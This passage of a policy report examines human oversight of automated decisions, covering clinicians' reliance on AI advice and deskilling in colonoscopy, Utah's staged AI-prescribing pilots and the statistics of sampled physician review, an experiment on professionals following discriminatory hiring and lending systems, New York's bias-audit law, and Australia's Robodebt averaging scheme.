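Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. In a 2021 experiment, Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short cases. Some cases came with advice from a machine-learning system and one of several kinds of explanation. The advice did not significantly improve how well the clinicians' choices matched those of an expert panel. When wrong advice came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose worse than they did with no advice.

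Training has limits as well. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Whether doctors lose skill

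The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI and 40.4 per cent without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI help in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Across 1,443 procedures, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a statistically significant drop.

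But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign who was exposed to AI or when. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, or something else may have changed at the centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI's usual marks were missing.

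A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had become significantly better or worse than before.

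The Norwegian result weakens the case for deskilling but does not refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were working without it at centres that still used it routinely. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, where a loss of attention might show first. The Norwegian study was too small to rule out a modest decline, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. Neither study followed doctors through years of AI use.

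### Safeguards beside the reader

A screening programme should automatically monitor its AI system for performance drift, a change in accuracy as patients, equipment or software change. When NHS researchers ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its threshold. Software updates can also change performance. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the version used in the Swedish trial. That is an improvement, but a hospital with the newer version is not using the system that the trial tested.

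An individual radiologist would struggle to notice such changes. At the trial's detection rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year helps to find about 32 cancers. If detection fell by a tenth, they would help to find about three fewer, which could easily be chance. A programme the size of the trial's AI group would find 34 fewer. Its managers can also track figures that change sooner, such as the share of examinations with each score and the share of women recalled. The Swedish researchers monitored recalls throughout the trial and planned to consider stopping it if detection fell to 3 per 1,000.

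Without such checks, a poor system can stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The need for monitoring is well documented, but none of these studies tested how many missed diagnoses it prevents.

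A second reading of selected cases has the best evidence, because the Swedish trial used it. Its weakness is that the AI system selects the cases, so a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who also sees the score. Programmes could send a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist who cannot see the score. They could also record each reader's first judgement and, if the reader changes it to agree with the system, refer the case to a colleague. That would preserve correct first judgements like those that Schlicker's participants gave up. The Swedish trial did not test either measure.

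Another arrangement keeps the radiologists independent of the AI system. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI result. The system could send a high-scoring case to a joint discussion even if both had cleared it. This arrangement worked better than ordinary double reading, but it does not reduce the radiologists' reading.

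Seeded test cases, like the false threats that airports insert into X-ray images, would show whether readers still find cancers that the AI system misses. Taib's experiment shows that researchers can measure this using old mammograms with known outcomes. A programme could mix a few such cases into ordinary work, provided its software removed them before anyone sent a recall letter. Epping's experiment with images of blood cells suggests that frequent test cases could also help readers miss fewer cancers, but evidence of this from breast screening is missing.

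Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution, but none of these studies tested whether it prevents deskilling. Sánchez proposes auditing doctors' unaided performance and acknowledges that this, too, needs testing. In the Swedish trial, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read, so they worked without AI about half the time. Their detection rate without AI was 5.0 per 1,000, the same as in the programme before the trial. A hospital that uses AI for every examination removes that practice, so it cannot assume that its radiologists will keep their skill as these did. It could keep some sessions free of AI and compare each radiologist's results in those sessions from year to year.

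## AI prescriptions in Utah: physician review that loosens in stages

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 is designed to need much less human checking than the Swedish screening trial, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. An AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribes acne treatment to people who have not visited a doctor. If the pilot goes as planned, physicians will eventually review only about a tenth of its prescriptions. Nolla says the system is the first AI that an American state regulator has authorised to issue initial prescriptions rather than renewals.

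### How the pilot works

Patients must be at least 18 and pay $4.99 a month. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), they verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Patients then check in every week. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that those who aren't getting better go to one of the company's clinicians.

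Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for that rule also signs. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from launch and requires the company to follow the safety protocol it proposed. It also forbids Nolla from advertising the arrangement as a state endorsement. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can end such an agreement at any time or extend it up to twice, by a year each time.

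### What review can stop at each stage

| Stage | Physician review | What review can still stop | What it can only reveal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | A wrong drug or a missed exclusion, if the photos or answers show it | Side effects and treatment that does not work |
| Up to 500 patients, at least 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The rest of a mistaken treatment, but not its start | Harm in the first days, and faults that could affect later patients |
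| After that | A physician reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician | The rest of a mistaken treatment, if it is in the sample or the patient reports a problem | Most other errors that the sample happens to include |

In the first stage, either physician can block a prescription. But both see only what the patient supplied, so neither can catch an error that depends on a pregnancy the patient did not mention or a mark outside the photographs.

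In the second stage, the AI prescribes on its own, and a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week before a physician sees the case. This delay matters less for acne than for many diseases, because a physician who finds the mistake can tell the patient to stop, and the skin will usually recover.

By the third stage, reviewers will not see most wrong prescriptions unless there is a noticeable problem. The monthly sample mainly helps later patients, because it can reveal a fault that Nolla then corrects.

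To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops (the automatic rules that exclude certain patients) and written approval from the state. The adverse-event target is easy to meet, since acne creams rarely cause serious harm even when they are the wrong treatment. Acne treatments commonly take two or three months to work, so a four-week stage can end before anyone knows whether they have worked.

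### How much a clean record proves

If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through the first 100 cases without an error is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent, so 100 error-free cases would rule out error rates above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. After 500 error-free cases, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent.

These limits hold only if reviewers recognise every error. Reviewers may miss some, as in the heart-sound experiment, where few doctors noticed that an AI system was failing. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a clean record rules out only error rates above about 6 per cent after 100 cases and 1.2 per cent after 500. Two physicians who each catch half would together catch three-quarters if their misses were independent, but probably fewer here, since they look at the same photographs and answers.

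Nolla also doesn't need a clean record to advance. It can have five disagreements in 100 cases, which is compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 10 per cent. Some disagreements will be harmless, such as which cream to try first. But physicians may be more likely to accept a finished prescription than to choose the same one themselves, which would raise agreement without making the AI more accurate.

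Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. KSL did not report the test's error rate. If reliable reviewers had found no errors in 10,000 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.03 per cent, far lower than the first two stages could establish with live patients. That limit would apply only to patients and photographs like those Nolla used.

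In the third stage, the strength of the evidence depends on how many prescriptions Nolla issues. Suppose it issues 300 a month, so that a physician reviews 30, and 2 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong. The sample would contain at least one error in about 45 per cent of months (1 − 0.98³⁰). If the physician recognises half of the errors, they would find at least one in about 26 per cent of months.

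If 2 per cent of cases contained an error and 30 were reviewed each month, a perfect reviewer would have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one error over three months. A reviewer who catches half of errors would have a 60 per cent chance. Finding one error in 30 cases would reveal little about how common errors are, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 per cent. If the error rate doubled to 4 per cent, the share of months with an error in the sample would rise from 45 to 71 per cent, but it could take many months to distinguish that change from chance.

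If 2 per cent of prescriptions contain an error, a reviewer who catches every error would have to check 149 prescriptions in a month to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A 10 per cent sample is that large only if Nolla issues about 1,500 prescriptions a month. While the service is small, a minimum number of reviews would therefore be a better rule than a percentage.

### The permitted drugs and the other safeguards

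Nolla's AI may prescribe only mild treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order pills, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Software can enforce this limit by checking each prescription against a list, even if the AI has misread the patient's face.

The exclusion rules are less dependable because they need correct information about the patient. The system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe. An identity check can establish age, but the patient has to disclose a pregnancy. If the AI itself judges how severe the acne is, it can underestimate a severe case, and the rule meant to exclude that patient then won't apply.

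The limited range of drugs probably protects patients more than the review, at least after the first stage. At 300 prescriptions a month and a 2 per cent error rate, the AI would write 72 wrong prescriptions a year, and the monthly samples would include about seven. The drug list makes all 72 less dangerous. Most would lead to irritated skin or acne that lasts longer than it should, whereas a single wrong prescription for isotretinoin could harm a child for life.

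The list does not help when the AI mistakes another disease for acne. An azelaic acid cream is mild, but patients who use it on a skin cancer delay the treatment they need. Physicians in the first stage might catch such a mistake. Later, catching it would depend mainly on the weekly check-ins, which refer patients whose skin does not improve. Patients can also message a physician at any time for no extra charge, which helps those who already suspect something is wrong.

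Nolla must report a serious adverse event or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, such a report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns the system to full physician review. Nolla also files monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement, referrals and complaints, and outside auditors check its decision logs. The 24-hour rule allows a single event to trigger the pause before a pattern appears in sampled cases, but someone first has to notice the event and connect it with the treatment.

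The contract bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The company must also carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money for claims. These rules give it a financial reason to prevent errors. But every prescription is issued under the licence of a physician, who by the third stage will not have seen most of them. The physician could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of an automated system they had little control over. It would be fairer to hold physicians responsible for the protocol and the quality of the sampling than for individual prescriptions they never saw.

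### The earlier programme for renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot, announced in January 2026, lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, but not start a treatment or change a dose. It covers a much wider range of drugs, 191 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The state excluded controlled substances, and patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician.

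A clinician's earlier decision protects the patient from many of the errors that Nolla's AI could make, but not from later changes in the patient's health. Some of the drugs are also more dangerous than an acne cream. The state has since removed two from the list, butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms).

The state also changed the rule for moving to lighter review. At first, physicians had to check renewals only until patients had filled 250 prescriptions in total. With about 190 drugs covered, that averaged fewer than two prescriptions per drug, and some drugs might not have come up at all. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. If there are no errors in those 250, the upper limit on the group's error rate is about 1.2 per cent, although errors with a rarely used drug could still go unnoticed among the common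 ones. Once a group reaches 250 and the state approves, the AI may send renewals straight to a pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a physician at the company, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, has stricter targets than Nolla. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals before they reach the pharmacy and must agree with more than 98 per cent. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, and the target for agreement rises to above 99 per cent. The AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it hands patients who show signs of mania or suicidal thoughts over to a clinician.

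The higher targets are less demanding than they look, because a renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision and the answer is usually yes. If physicians would refuse only 1 request in 100, an AI that approved everything would agree with them 99 per cent of the time. The state should therefore also ask how often the AI refuses renewals that physicians would refuse. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, but that figure does not measure this.

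### Objections and replies

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of objection to the Doctronic pilot on 20 April, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that examines proposals before the state approves them, and the director of the AI office told KSL that board members had helped to develop the Nolla pilot. These steps address the complaint about consultation, but not whether the physician review is adequate.

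One pharmacist argued in Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. More physician review would not solve this, because a physician who sees the same information does not have the reading either. The system needs the measurement, or a rule against renewing the prescription without a recent one.

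In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered a related remedy, making the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The memo weighed the benefits against how much information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair standard for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but a clinician with an incomplete record can still examine the patient or call a colleague.

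Others object to the principle. Robert Steinbrook of the watchdog group Public Citizen called the Doctronic pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice" in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* (Mole, 2026), and urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to act. Researchers at Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned whether existing law allows a machine to prescribe independently. Utah responds that its agreements relax only state rules and leave the FDA's powers intact. Whether the FDA should regulate these systems as devices remains unsettled.

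The state's AI office also points to the three stages in response to the charge that AI is prescribing without human oversight. That is a good answer for Nolla's first 100 patients. From the second stage on, the AI does prescribe by itself, and the better defence is that the state allows this only where a mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Supporters argue that patients are already being harmed under the current system. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Only some of those patients stopped because they could not get a renewal, so the figure overstates what the pilot could achieve. The argument is even weaker for acne, although long waits for dermatologists are a burden, and Fadul hopes AI will give them more time to treat melanoma.

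Nolla's first two stages must last at least 12 weeks together, so the third cannot begin before 28 December 2026, and nobody yet knows how well the monthly samples work. Fadul already hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Nolla is also exploring birth control. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that those uses are safe, because it would partly reflect how little harm the creams can do. The state should therefore make Nolla start again, with physicians approving every prescription, for each new drug or group of patients.

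## Hiring and lending: discrimination that single decisions do not show

A recruiter who reviews one rejected job application usually cannot tell whether the rejection was discriminatory, because the applicant might have failed for ordinary reasons, whereas a physician who reviews one of Nolla's acne prescriptions can often tell whether the treatment is wrong. Discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, for example when a lender accepts 50 per cent of male applicants but 40 per cent of female applicants with similar finances. Reviewing files one at a time is therefore a poor way to find it, even for a careful reviewer who wants to be fair.

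### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people in Germany and Italy, half from human resources and half from banking.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also decided how much they would pay back if someone lent them 100 points and they turned these into 300. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well at each task. The discriminatory systems used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The fair systems left out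 gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair system and 477 with a discriminatory one. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the person they chose solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

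Participants largely ignored both the fair and the discriminatory systems, and were no more likely to follow the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums solved by the chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
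| Hiring: sums solved by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Participants without AI did about as well as random choice, and AI did not help. They would have earned the most by always following the discriminatory system. Both systems may perform worse than the table suggests, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Even so, an employer that rewards recruiters only for results may be rewarding them for accepting discriminatory advice.

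### How the AI systems changed people's choices

Without AI, participants who had to choose between an otherwise similar man and woman chose the woman about 54 per cent of the time. This preference came from the human resources staff, while the bankers showed no clear preference. Participants also tended to favour applicants from their own country.

With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. With the discriminatory system, participants chose Italians less often. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias without AI.

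The discriminatory system also moved choices towards men, but Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result in two ways. In their detailed analysis, the system reduced an existing bias against men and produced a bias against women only among male participants. In their summary, it produced a bias against women overall. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, also reports an overall bias against women. They chart the effects of the AI systems without giving exact figures, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

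The researchers also tested whether a fair system could help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires the man unless the woman is at least two points better, and she is actually one point better. With an accurate AI score, the manager always picks the man. Without one, the manager might overestimate the woman and hire her. They found no sign of this effect, since participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

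Other experiments have found that people follow biased advice much more readily. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* (HCAMag) describes a University of Washington study in which 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 jobs. Their choices mirrored the racial bias of the simulated AI, even when that bias was moderate. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a rate far above the 55 per cent in the European experiment. The European participants had stated their own preferences just before they chose, which may have made them more independent. But people who ignore a biased system may still discriminate because of their own biases.

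### Why staff put the company first

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, seven of whom also joined group workshops. Interviewees generally said they would follow their employer's policy even if it favoured people with certain characteristics. One banker asked whose perspective the AI should take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

Even a recruiter who notices that a system favours younger applicants may assume that the company wants it to. Participants asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Guidance would help only if the company had decided what counted as unfair and was willing to accept the drawbacks of avoiding it.

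Participants' accounts of their behaviour were unreliable. Those who said they had relied on the AI were not measurably more likely to follow it. People who knew their system used gender and nationality rated it no less fair than others rated the fair system. Employers therefore cannot rely on overseers' own reports to find out whether oversight works.

### What a simulated choice can and cannot show

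Because the researchers assigned the AI systems at random, they could separate the effect of the advice from differences between the people who received it. They also knew how every applicant had performed, including those whom participants rejected, whereas a real employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

But the experiment cannot show how much discrimination occurs in real companies. Participants received a few euros for choosing between short profiles, and nobody lost a job or a home because of their choices. Most pairs differed in gender or nationality, which may have drawn attention to those traits. Participants could not speak to applicants or check references, and they did not have to defend their choices to a colleague or a court. These conditions could make discrimination more or less common than at work. The interviews help explain the results, but the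 13 people interviewed were volunteers, and too few to represent two professions in two countries.

Research in a working company avoids some of these problems. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender balance of candidates chosen by AI, by recruiters and by the two together at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The jobs are real, but recruiters choose whether to look at the AI's suggestions, so those who do may differ from those who do not.

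### Why a careful reviewer can miss a large gap

Suppose a lender accepts 50 per cent of applicants from group A and 40 per cent of equally qualified applicants from group B. A reviewer who looks at 20 files from each group would expect ten acceptances from A and eight from B. But in samples this small, chance moves the difference by about three acceptances in either direction, so group B would do at least as well as group A in nearly a third of such samples.

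The number of cases needed from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that exists. With rates of 50 and 40 per cent, the lender needs about 385 cases from each group. With 20 from each, its chance of detecting the gap is only about 10 per cent.

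Smaller gaps take far more data to detect. The lender needs about 1,560 cases from each group to distinguish 50 from 45 per cent. An employer that accepts 5 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another needs about 6,700 applicants from each, even though the second group's chances are again a fifth lower.

A more attentive reviewer would not solve this problem. A reviewer who reads 385 files from each group could find the gap only by recording every outcome and comparing the totals, which a computer does better. Many reviewers also see only the applicants the AI has shortlisted, so they have no rejections to compare.

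In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, researchers gave people 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI system had graded. Many went through the answers one by one, although they found this ineffective and frustrating. Someone who reviews job applications one by one may find an obvious mistake, such as an overlooked degree, but will probably miss a pattern spread across hundreds of files.

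### Testing before use

Before using a system, an employer or lender can run it on past applications and compare the results by group. This requires knowing each applicant's group, having enough access to run the system, and choosing a definition of fairness.

That choice affects who gets a loan. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A lender that knew this in advance could lend to those 90 people and no one else. It would then treat all the applicants who would repay the same way, but it would accept 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. To accept 45 per cent of each group, it would have to refuse five men who would repay and lend to five women who would not. Testing cannot determine which standard the lender should use.

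Protecting several groups at once can also be difficult. Gaudeul and colleagues first tried software that adjusts the training data to reduce bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together. They then removed both traits from the data, and the hiring system's estimated accuracy fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Removing a trait does not guarantee equal results, because other information can still indicate it. A career break, for example, may suggest that an applicant is a mother.

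Testing the AI alone also does not show what people do with its advice. The fair system ignored nationality, yet German participants who used it still favoured Germans. An employer should therefore test its staff's final decisions as well as the system's recommendations.

### Monitoring outcomes by group

Once a system is in use, the organisation can keep comparing final decisions by group, a form of systemic oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring what happens after people have acted on the AI's advice, and reviewing the cases in which they override it. The Jobindex study suggests that employers could usefully check three stages separately: the AI's list, the recruiters' choices from that list and the candidates they add themselves. This would let an employer see at which stage a gap between groups begins.

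Monitoring fails if the organisation does not know applicants' gender or ethnic origin, or if too many applicants decline to give this information. Small employers may need years to collect enough cases. The AI's supplier could combine results from many employers, but a combined figure could hide discrimination at one of them.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If no real gaps exist, an organisation that makes 20 independent comparisons has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5 per cent level. A real gap may also reflect differences in relevant qualifications. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic change to the acceptance rates.

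### Paired test applications

Investigators can also submit two applications that differ only in a trait such as the applicant's gender. They can then see what would have happened to the same person if that trait had been different, which an ordinary file cannot show. Suppose an employer treats the two applicants differently in 30 out of 100 pairs, and favours the man in 21 of those 30. If gender made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur only about 4 per cent of the time.

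Testers with direct access to the software can easily run thousands of pairs of applications that differ in one detail. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, even one pair with different results shows that the detail mattered. Testers without access have to send fictitious applications, which is harder in lending because banks check identities and credit histories.

Paired tests detect only the effects of differences that testers think to create. If both applications show continuous employment, the test will not detect a penalty for career breaks, which women may have more often.

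### New York City's audit law

An independent audit can use any of these methods without relying on the employer to judge itself. New York City requires such audits for some hiring tools under Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first law of its kind in the United States. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Employers that do not comply face civil penalties.

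The audits calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. With rates of 40 and 50 per cent, the ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer can therefore argue that it does not apply because its recruiters make up their own minds, even if they usually follow the AI.

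Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years of enforcement and called the city's efforts "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one.

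The agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or publish an audit. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reprinted the Comptroller's summary, notes that applicants therefore often do not know that AI is screening them. A regulator that relies on employers to disclose their own use of AI will tend to miss those with the most to hide. It needs the power to inspect hiring systems and records, and staff who can interpret them.

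The agency's enforcement may now improve. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has more money, more staff and a commissioner who favours aggressive enforcement, although these changes apply to its work as a whole. Even with better enforcement, testing a tool would not test the hiring decisions people make with it.

### Complaints and lawsuits

A complaint can prompt an investigation that the employer would not have started. But like an appeal, it depends on the applicant suspecting a problem, and a single rejection letter rarely contains evidence of discrimination. The Comptroller's auditors also criticised how New York City's agency handled complaints.

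Lawsuits can give applicants access to data they could not obtain by themselves. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two American cases that could expand this access. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether applicants can bring discrimination claims against a hiring system's supplier. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether applicant scores fall under the federal rules for consumer reports, which let people see and dispute information about themselves.

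Mills also reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued against enforcing disparate impact law, which concerns practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Statistical gaps are central evidence in disparate impact cases. If federal agencies stop pursuing such cases, applicants will depend more on state regulators and private lawsuits, which are slow.

### What remains for people

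People still have to choose the standard of fairness, within the law. Senior managers should make that choice openly and record its drawbacks, because the interviews suggest that recruiters will otherwise follow whatever they believe the company wants. Applicants and the groups that represent them should also have a say, because a bad standard harms applicants.

Individual reviewers are more useful for judging unusual circumstances. One banker told the researchers that staff could depart from an AI system's risk estimate if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their decision. The customer might explain a missed payment or a year without work. Reviewers should record their reasons so that the organisation can check whether they make such exceptions equally often for different groups.

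When monitoring or an audit finds unjustified discrimination, someone must have the authority to change the system or stop using it. A recruiter can override one applicant's low score, but the system will go on giving similar applicants low scores. The employer may have to remove an input, ask the supplier to retrain the system or return to manual selection. It should then reconsider the applicants the faulty system rejected, and collect enough new decisions to find out whether the change worked.

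## Welfare decisions: when the fault lies in the policy or the organisation

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a system later nicknamed Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments from people who in many cases owed nothing. The fault lay in the rule the system applied to everyone, so unlike discrimination in a hiring system, it could be found without statistics. Government lawyers had questioned the rule before the scheme began. The system did simple arithmetic and was not AI in the current sense, but the same failure can occur in any system that applies a policy automatically.

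### How averaging created false debts

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. Under Australian law, a person's benefit each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had given the tax office. If the two differed, it told the person to explain the difference online.

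If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the employment period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the person's benefits as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully declares no income and receives $500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives her an income of $1,000 even in the fortnights when she had no work. At that income she would have been entitled to only $50, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, it bills her $5,850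 plus a 10 per cent penalty, for a total of $6,435.

Another woman who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid that income while claiming benefits for 13 fortnights, really would owe $5,850. Her employer would report the same annual total of $26,000, so nobody could tell from that figure which of the two women was overpaid.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

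### Which human checks the scheme removed

Accounts of how far people were involved differ partly because the scheme changed over time. Before 2015, the department used mismatched income figures only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to supply detailed payment records. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it matched their real earnings.

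In 2015 the department ran a pilot and a manual version of the new scheme. The department's successor, Services Australia, lists the manual version as the first of four. Staff handled these cases but relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. So a person was still involved after the department had dropped the most important check, finding out what the recipient had earned each fortnight.

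The online version removed most of the remaining human involvement in September 2016. The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how this version calculated and notified debts, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). After a trial with about 1,000 people, the department moved to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging.

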